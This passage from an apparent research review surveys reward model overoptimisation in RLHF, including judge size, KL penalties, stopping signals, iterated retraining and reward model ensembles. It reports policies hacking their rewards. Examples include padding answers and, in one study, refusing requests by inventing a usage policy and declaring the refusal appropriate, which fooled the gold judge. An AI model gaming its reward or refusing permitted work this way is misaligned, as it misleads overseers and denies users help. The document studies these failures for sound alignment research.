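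Two pairings in the creative-writing study total 12B parameters each, so comparing them gives a rough idea of whether extra parameters are more useful in the policy or the judge. The answer depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge reached 1645, while a 4B policy and an 8B judge reached 1513. With reasoning judges, the first pairing reached 1402 and the second 1488.

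Raychev and colleagues also varied the DPO coefficient that sets how strongly the loss holds the policy to its starting point. This coefficient is also written β, but it is unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation formulas. Against an answer-only judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest setting, 0.1, to 1122 at the weakest, 0.002, though not at every step in between. Within this range, holding the policy back lost more quality than it preserved. The 4B policy had not yet reached the point where training against this judge required such a constraint.

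### Reward models from 7B to 72B

The NVIDIA team behind Nemotron-Cascade, a family of 8B and 14B reasoning models released in December 2025, trained reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on preference pairs, then used each to train the same 7B policy. They compared the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests for which a language model judges the answers. The 72B reward model produced the best policy once scores were adjusted for style, such as length and formatting.

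The score of the policy trained with the 7B reward model depended heavily on whether the developers adjusted for style, and its responses grew longer as its reward rose. Response length was much more stable under the 72B reward model. The policy trained with the 72B model also scored about 3 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition, though the two policies' programming results differed by less than a point. The 7B and 72B reward models had scored 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, a fixed test of reward models, which gave little indication that the 7B model would reward padding.

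The larger reward model also seemed to make some other mitigations unnecessary. With the 7B reward model, training was stable for only 350 steps before it collapsed. The developers extended this to 950 steps by changing how they averaged the loss and squeezing the rewards into a fixed range. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without those changes, and the ArenaHard score was slightly higher when they were dropped along with the KL penalty (91.0 against 90.0). The two tests used different policies, so the larger reward model may not fully explain the difference in stability.

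A mitigation that looks essential in a small experiment may be compensating for a small reward model. If the developer's full-scale run uses a much better reward model, the experiment has tested the mitigation under conditions that run won't share. Conversely, a large reward model could make a small policy look safe without the mitigation, even though a larger policy might still need it.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

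A developer can't choose a reward model by accuracy alone, even if larger ones help partly because they are more accurate. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges but usually trained worse policies. The table shows how the difference in policy performance changed with policy size, using a 4B judge in every row.

| Policy size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy in peak gold rating | 95% interval |
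|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

With the 0.6B policy, the two judges differed little, with a slight advantage for the reasoning judge. That judge was also more accurate, so a researcher who had tested only this policy would have had good reason to choose it for a larger run, where it did far worse. The intervals cover uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between training runs, so the size of each difference is less certain than the table suggests.

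The timing of the peaks fits the same pattern. Under the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended, while the 4B policy peaked near step 320 and the 8B policy near step 130. In one run with a 4B policy, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Under the answer-only judge, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450. Both judges had 4B parameters, so the 8B policy's earlier peak under the reasoning judge depended on how the researchers had trained the judge as well as on its size.

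Further training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, not how its errors affect the policy. In DPO, how much reversing a verdict changes the update, and in what direction, depends on the two stories being compared. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. One makes scattered mistakes, so their effects partly cancel. The other always favours stories with a surprise ending, so its mistakes all push the policy towards such endings, and the policy soon writes little else. Raychev and colleagues derive the dependence on the pair mathematically, but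 they did not measure whether it caused the difference between their judges.

The gold judge may also have exaggerated the difference. It was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have similar biases to the answer-only judges. When a 235B Qwen3 model compared the best outputs from each kind of judge, it chose the answer-only judge's policy in 17 of 40 pairs with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or 27 and 33 wins. Both results are well below these numbers, and together they are compatible with no difference. The stories had also become repetitive. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the outputs from the answer-only judge's best snapshot had the same opening line.

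Liu, Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters to imitate its scores. An 8B Llama policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge received very high scores from the gold judge, but the same policy hacked its reward severely when trained with a 14B answer-only judge.

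A difference in training could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, whereas Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for correct verdicts. When Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning alone, their judges had the advantage only if the gold judge's reasoning was added back to the training. A reasoning judge may therefore need to learn the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict, which is possible only when a stronger judge can supply them.

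The policy succeeded by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its own refusal appropriate. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, was 15 times the policy's size, and the researchers had added an instruction against such manipulation to its prompt, but it still recorded this reward hacking as improvement. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of an ArenaHard benchmark, the 8B policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Making the reward model resemble a larger judge more closely can't protect against tricks that also fool the larger judge.

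### How much more data can achieve

Instead of enlarging the reward model, a developer can collect more comparisons. The bound that Aouad and colleagues proved implies a law for how far that helps:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K),

with M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy could safely move further. If log M is smaller, moving further uses the reward model beyond what its data support.

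The law comes from treating training as choosing from a pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so training can do no better than to pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, where σ is their standard deviation, so the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M. A divergence budget of K nats similarly limits selection to about what choosing the best of e^K samples would achieve.

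The returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons give log M = 9.2, so the policy should use about 9.2 nats. Doubling the data to 20,000 comparisons raises log M to 9.9 and the ceiling by only about 4%. Raising the ceiling by 41% would take 100 million comparisons, the square of the original number.

The ceiling is also lower for a larger policy if its responses vary less in quality. If σ drops by 20%, keeping the same absolute gain requires raising log M from 9.2 to 14.4, which takes about 1.8 million comparisons instead of 10,000. A better policy may not need the same gain, but a developer who wants it can't expect to get it by collecting a few times more data of the same kind.

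To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With the 0.6B reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiment therefore supports steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the square root.

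The fitted curves had a free starting height as well as a free slope, so the experiment did not test the percentages above, which assume strict proportionality. The formula is also a poor guide to the exact divergence at which to stop. Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats, which is less than log M once the dataset exceeds about 3,000 comparisons. If constants are ignored, gains should have stopped growing at that dataset size, but they kept following the curve up to 300,000 comparisons.

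Constants matter because they reflect most of what the theory leaves out. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, but the theory treats rewards as independent and represents all generalisation through p, the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons act like 100, and doubling them raises the ceiling by about 7% instead of 4%. A larger reward model may generalise better and so learn more from the same data. Aouad and colleagues found the same general curve at all three sizes, but they used one fixed policy and no reinforcement learning, so a trained policy might behave differently.

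The theory also assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare before learning anything about their quality. This excludes the common practice of collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses.

### Retraining as the policy changes

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those in the reward model's training data. In iterated RLHF, developers periodically pause policy training, collect comparisons of the policy's current responses, train a new reward model and resume. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of this retraining.

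They divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. One round covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k, and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k, gives a total of

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of retraining. It is proportional to d, so retraining should matter more for heavily optimised policies. Retraining does not change α, so it does not remove the effect of ordinary noise in the reward.

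With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a single reward model, the gold reward peaked at 1.79, at a distance of 4.48. Splitting that distance into four rounds would raise the gold reward to 4.28. Most of the benefit comes early, since the second round adds 1.24, the third 0.73 and the fourth 0.52.

The assumptions can't hold for long. If the policy can also move further, the formula predicts that the new turning point is k times as far away and the peak is k times as high, so a hundred rounds would bring a hundred times the gain. But a policy that already writes excellent answers has little left to gain, so α must eventually fall. Very short rounds are also a problem, because the formula is unreliable at small distances. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not estimate that number.

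*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the practice over four rounds with a 410M policy, reward models of 70M and 160M, and a 7B gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds. This flattening resembles the diminishing benefit in the formula, but it isn't a direct test because each round was a full training run instead of a share of a fixed distance.

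Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, much better than using only the latest data or averaging the old and new reward models. Each round supplied preferences on only 1,000 instructions, below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues had found. Pooling may therefore have helped partly by providing enough data, regardless of how recent it was.

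The policy each round started from also mattered. Returning to the original policy every time was reliable but lost earlier progress. Continuing from the latest policy kept that progress, but a policy that had overoptimised early often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues justified using a single small policy partly by citing the earlier finding that policy size did not affect overoptimisation. That finding came from two policies, so it only weakly supports applying Wolf and colleagues' results to models hundreds of times larger.

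Collecting human comparisons in every round is slow, so some newer methods update the reward model during training without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the reward model the policy's internal activations along with the text. At every step, the method updates a small part of the reward model, using the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt as the preferred and rejected responses.

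The test used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each response with a reference system's, and the score is adjusted for length. An 8B Llama policy won 29.5% of comparisons after training with a frozen reward model and 35.6% with the updated one. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the activations, gave 32.0%. A 3B Qwen policy improved less, from 22.7% to 25.8%. The larger policy gained about twice as much, but the reward model was also a Llama model, so the difference may come from the shared model family rather than size.

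These gains do not clearly show protection against reward hacking. The reward model learns from its own rankings, so if the policy has found an exploit, the exploiting response will often rank highest and the update will reinforce the mistake. On a summarisation task, updating only the final layer lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%, although the full method raised it to 81.0%. Huang and colleagues report final win rates and rising rewards but no gold curve during training, so they could have missed a later decline. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-generated rewards often fail without outside preference data. They also warn that a policy and reward model that adapt to each other can settle on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

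Video generation has the same problem with fixed reward models. In *CoRe* (2026), a 1.3B video model trained against a fixed reward model earned rising rewards while its image quality declined. *CoRe* proposes continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples. It argues that the reward model may be accurate on its original data but have had no training on the unusual samples that optimisation produces. If so, a larger reward model trained on the same data would address the problem only indirectly.

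Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct its errors as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads the policy's responses during training, focusing on those that the current update reinforces. When it finds a pattern of reward hacking, it describes the pattern, and a judge penalises later responses that match the description. This adds information that the reward model lacks, but only about exploits that the separate model can recognise, so the correction also fails if the policy becomes capable enough to fool that model.

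## Do KL limits and stopping rules tuned on a small policy still work on a large one?

Improving a reward model is expensive, so developers also limit how far the policy can move, to keep it from exploiting the reward model's errors. They often choose the limit by trial and error on small policies. Whether the same limit works for a larger policy depends on whether it sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the distance moved or the number of training steps.

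### Penalties, budgets and stopping rules

A KL penalty reduces the average reward by λ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, so a larger λ keeps the two closer together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens of a response and add the reward model's score at the end. The penalty for each token is λ times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the starting policy. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the logarithm is 1.61, and with λ = 0.05 the penalty reduces the reward by 0.08 points.

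With a KL budget, the developer instead measures the divergence during training and stops when it reaches a fixed value, such as 20 nats. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is simpler still. The developer can also monitor a signal that should change when gold reward peaks, such as the score from a second evaluator.

A KL penalty coefficient λ tuned on a small policy can let a large one move a different distance from its starting point. If proxy rewards under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus the penalty has a KL divergence of s²/(2λ²) from the starting policy. With λ = 0.2, that is 12.5 nats when s is 1 but 4.5 nats when s is 0.6. So if a larger policy's responses vary less in proxy reward, with s at 0.6 instead of 1, the same λ holds it closer to its start, and the developer would have to lower λ to 0.12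 to restore the distance to 12.5 nats.

A step count tuned on a small policy can also stop a larger one too early or too late. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Their 6B policy diverged more slowly than their 1.2B one but peaked at almost the same divergence, so the smaller policy's step count would have stopped the 6B policy too early. Under the reasoning judge used by Raychev and colleagues, the 8B policy peaked about 190 steps before the 4B one, so a step count tuned on the 4B policy would have kept training the 8B policy for about 190 steps past its peak.

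### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B reward model with KL penalties of several strengths. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, at a smaller KL divergence. But at any given divergence, gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

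The KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence but did not raise gold reward. This widened the gap between the two and made proxy reward a worse guide to quality, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which also slows divergence from the starting policy. This seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

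Liu and colleagues found much the same with their 8B policy and 14B answer-only judge. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The two experiments used different model families, algorithms and rewards, which suggests that the finding isn't specific to one small model. But they don't show how the best penalty changes with policy size, because each used only one size.

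The penalty may do so little because it measures distance from the starting policy, whereas a reward model is reliable near its own training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the responses a policy produced during RLHF and separated those containing any token that the reward model's training data did not support, given the preceding text. They paired each response with one from the starting policy and checked whether the reward model agreed with a gold model about which was better. It agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

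A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving towards both supported and unsupported responses. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from unsupported responses may also prevent improvements that the reward model could have judged correctly. Dai and colleagues instead reduced the estimated value of unsupported tokens only, which worked better than the existing methods they compared it with.

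Their finding suggests how a KL budget could fail on a larger policy. If the developer trained the reward model on comparisons of a small policy's responses, a larger policy may write responses that those comparisons don't cover, even before optimization begins. The reward model would then be less reliable before the policy had used any of a 20-nat budget. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this with their 6B policy, but its responses may have been similar enough to the 1.2B policy's for the same reward model to score both reliably.

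### Reasoning models often train without the penalty

A developer may test a KL penalty on a small model and then leave it out of the main run, because the penalty is now optional in much reasoning-model training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept a KL term when training the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), but found that different domains needed different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results. The company trained the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with settings close to those of its earlier models, so it probably still varied the penalty by domain.

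*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, with no KL term. The reward depends on whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. This check has fewer errors for the policy to exploit than a model of human preferences, so keeping the policy close to its starting point is less useful as protection. Doing so can also hold back a policy that needs to learn long chains of reasoning it rarely produced before.

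DAPO does limit how much each update can change the policy. In this version, the training objective gives no added benefit for raising a token's probability by more than 28%, or lowering it by more than 20%, relative to the policy that generated the response. These limits slow the policy's movement but don't cap how far it can move over many updates, because the updated policy generates the next batch of responses and the limits are then measured from it.

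Some developers drop the KL penalty because computing it requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that it could not fit both copies on the two GPUs available. The second copy takes more memory as the policy grows, so a developer could easily have enough memory for it in a small test but not in the main run.

Others keep a KL term for stability. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard algorithm without one collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error rate rose during training. But that term measured divergence from the recent policy that generated the responses, so it limited how fast the policy changed. This result is poor evidence that limiting the policy's total distance from its starting point prevents reward hacking.

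A penalty on total distance can also become too strong as training continues. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses earlier work in which the penalty eventually outweighed the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and λ is 0.01, a divergence of 100 nats cancels the whole reward. Long reasoning makes this more likely when the penalty is summed over tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer loses 0.04 points, but a 10,000-token answer loses 2. Some implementations avoid this by averaging over tokens, so the same λ can produce penalties of very different sizes in two training programs.

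One remedy is to periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. This allows learning to continue, but the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from the original. *Gradient Regularization* instead favours penalising large gradients, so that the policy settles where small changes to its weights matter less. In its RLHF and mathematics experiments, this worked better than either using or dropping the KL penalty.

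### How much a wrong budget costs

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(α − β log d), shows what happens when a budget no longer matches the policy. Its slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at the turning point d*, where

log d* = α/β − 1.

At that distance the expression in brackets equals β, so the peak gold reward is βd*.

Suppose a developer tunes a KL limit on a small policy with the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, so that gold reward peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats (d = 4.48). If β is 0.5 for the larger policy, log d* is 1, so the peak moves to d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and gold reward there is 1.36. Training the larger policy to the old limit of 20 nats gives a gold reward of 1.12, which is 18% below its peak. Proxy reward would probably still be rising, so the developer could not use it to detect the mistake.

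The budget can also be too tight. If β falls to 0.3, stopping at 20 nats gives a reward of 2.46 out of a possible 3.09. This is 20% below the maximum, although still better than anything the small policy achieved.

If training stops at x times the distance at which gold reward peaks, the policy gets x(1 − log x) times the peak reward, whatever the values of α and β.

| Distance moved, as a multiple of d* | KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of peak gold reward |
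|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 97% |
| 1.65 | 2.72 | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

Small errors in distance hardly matter because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. If a larger policy covers 20% less distance in the same number of steps, keeping the small policy's step count loses about 2% of the peak. With large errors, overshooting is worse than undershooting. Stopping at half the right distance loses 15%, but going twice as far loses 39%, and at 2.72 times the distance the policy is no better than before training. Stopping early is safer when a developer is unsure where the peak lies.

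The peak is also harder to locate when the reward model is good. A 10% rise in β lowers d* by about 20% when α/β is 2.5, but by about 37% when α/β is 5. The better reward model still allows more gold reward, but setting its KL limit requires a more precise estimate of β.

### Does β change with policy size?

The best evidence that a KL budget can transfer is still that reward peaked at the same KL for the 1.2B and 6B policies. Since peak reward is βd* and the larger policy gained less, the formula implies that α and β were both lower for it by the same proportion, so the budget didn't change. This is reassuring for a fivefold increase in size, but it doesn't show that α/β stays constant over a hundredfold increase.

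The evidence that β depends on the reward model is much clearer, because β fell as Gao and colleagues made the reward model larger. If a developer tests a small policy with a small reward model and then enlarges both, the old KL budget will probably be too tight. Keeping the reward model fixed avoids this, but a more capable policy may still find new errors in it, which would raise β/α. The 8B policy's early peak under the reasoning judge might reflect such a rise, or the policy might only have moved away from its starting point faster.

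Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared more sizes, using methods that need no separate reward model. These methods start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response becomes more likely as its reward rises. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = λ · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy),

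plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels in comparisons. Putting this into the usual reward model loss lets developers train the policy directly on preference pairs. DPO is the best-known example. Rafailov and colleagues also tested IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC, which stops pushing once the margin is large enough.

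They trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For each method and size, they tried seven values of λ, with smaller values allowing a larger KL divergence. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Win rates generally rose with divergence at first and then fell, as gold reward does in ordinary RLHF. When λ was small, the 6.9B model's win rate often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

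The 1B model moved much further than the larger models at the same values of λ and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimised less, and with IPO it did so hardly or not at all. A λ chosen to restrain the 1B model would therefore have been unnecessarily strict for the 6.9B model.

But in these methods the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so the policy also acts as the reward model and can't outgrow it. The improvement from 1B to 6.9B could just as well come from the larger reward model as from the larger policy. It therefore doesn't show whether a large policy would be safe at the same λ with a small, separate reward model.

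Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the exploitable errors either. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which one person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely. The policy can make them so by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both a probability near zero and almost always producing the third. Nothing in the data rules out the second solution.

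This makes it hard to find a stopping signal in the training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting people's preferences had little or no relation to the win rate of the policy's summaries. With IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better.

The formula R(d) = d(α − β log d) also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. Forecasts depend on which of these two is used, because they put the peak in different places when extrapolated beyond the data. The evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula for the turning point.

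Features other than length were exploitable too. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for response length to the 2.8B model's training. It changed the win rate at each KL divergence but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller models, so a length correction might help a 6.9B model less than a test on a 1B model suggests.

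### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a stopping signal that doesn't require a second evaluator and tested it at three policy sizes. Their policies answered open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular symptom. A language model verifier marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met.

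The researchers trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy twice in each subject, once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They measured true performance on the rubric with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never affected training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier did so on 92% in both subjects. Every run used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

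Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three members reject only the first, the rate is 50%. The measure is cautious because a criterion counts only if the whole panel rejects it.

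With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit in both subjects was undeserved. Proxy reward kept rising, but the reward calculated from the panel's judgements levelled off. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The KL penalty did not prevent exploitation of the weak verifier, and without unpenalised runs we can't tell whether it reduced it.

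The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors, but the mix was nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. At least for this policy, longer training produced more of these errors but no new kinds.

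Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write 10 answers to each question. They then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy with and without the rubric in its prompt. The self-internalization gap is

average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it.

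If these averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write the same answers unprompted as it would when following the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. Training should stop when the gap is closest to zero.

The signal depends on the policy writing good answers when it has the rubric, which the 7B policy did throughout the weak-verifier runs. Before training, its answers with the rubric already earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine, more than it ever earned without the rubric. Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while proxy reward was highest at or near the end.

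The researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier and 14B and 32B policies. The table compares the step where the signal was best with the step where the panel's reward peaked.

| Policy size | Step chosen by the signal | Step with the highest panel reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 250 | 250 |
| 14B | 200 | 200 |
| 32B | 325 | 400 |

The signal transferred better than a fixed step count would have. Stopping every run at step 250, which was best for the 7B policy, would have been 50 steps late for the 14B policy and 150 steps early for the 32B policy. However, the 32B run ended at step 400, and its panel reward might have kept rising with more training. If so, the signal was more than 75 steps early.

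Stopping where the signal indicated left panel reward at most 0.13% below its highest value at any size. Stopping where proxy reward was highest left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below. These differences are small partly because they are percentages of the whole score, which includes the reward the policy could already get before training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the 7B policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Each size had only one training run, so the exact steps could vary by chance.

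A much stronger policy could weaken the signal by writing answers that satisfy the rubric's wording without being good, because the gap would then measure progress towards those answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the quality of answers written with the rubric, but only for the 7B policy, so a developer using the signal on a larger policy would need to repeat that check.

The signal also cannot detect flaws in the rubric. After training with the strong verifier in medicine, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

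The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including things and slightly fewer of the others, while its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary this balance to test whether it caused the decline.

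A stronger verifier reduced the damage, roughly halving the fall in overall quality in medicine, but it could not penalise faults that the rubric left out. The self-internalization gap also misses these faults because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. In the strong-verifier runs, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training a policy whose answers were already worse overall than the original policy's.

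## Do reward model ensembles and bias corrections hold against a stronger policy?

Limiting how far a policy moves leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can instead make those errors harder to exploit, either by scoring each response with several reward models (an ensemble) or by correcting the biases of a single one. Both approaches have worked in small experiments, but almost none of these varied the size of the policy. Predictions about stronger policies therefore depend mainly on which errors each method can remove.

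### Combining several scores

Suppose five reward models score two responses. All five give 2 points to response A. Four give 1 point to response B, and the fifth, which has a blind spot, gives it 8. B wins by 2.4 to 2 if the developer averages the scores, but A wins by 2 to 1 if the developer uses each response's lowest score.

A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score, usually a multiple of the scores' variance. B's scores have a variance of 7.84, so subtracting half of that from its average leaves −1.52. A's result stays at 2 because its scores don't vary. The worst-score rule and the disagreement penalty both prevent a policy from exploiting one faulty reward model, but if all five overrated B, it would win under all three rules.

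### The first experiments, in 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, October 2023) tested the three rules using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4B parameters and the gold model had 7B. Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, either 7M, 44M or 1.3B parameters. These five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, so they differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, 25% of the labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

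With 44M reward models and best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the worst-score rule and the disagreement penalty did not. Under reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered gold reward.

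Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of different-sized reward models against the same policy. The policy was 200 times the size of each of the smallest reward models, which had 7M parameters, and only slightly larger than each of the largest, which had 1.3B. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3B parameters. But because the study didn't include a larger policy, it could not tell whether the same ensemble would have failed against one.

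Two months later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B), changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

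The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At 220M, their accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But at all three sizes, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

Reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Both did better than a single reward model. The ensemble members in the October experiment had differed only in fine-tuning seed.

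Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the worst score worked less well than averaging, taking the median or penalising disagreement. Taking the worst score or the median requires scores that are comparable across reward models, but the standard loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. One reward model could therefore score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do and always supply the worst score. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty to the loss that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

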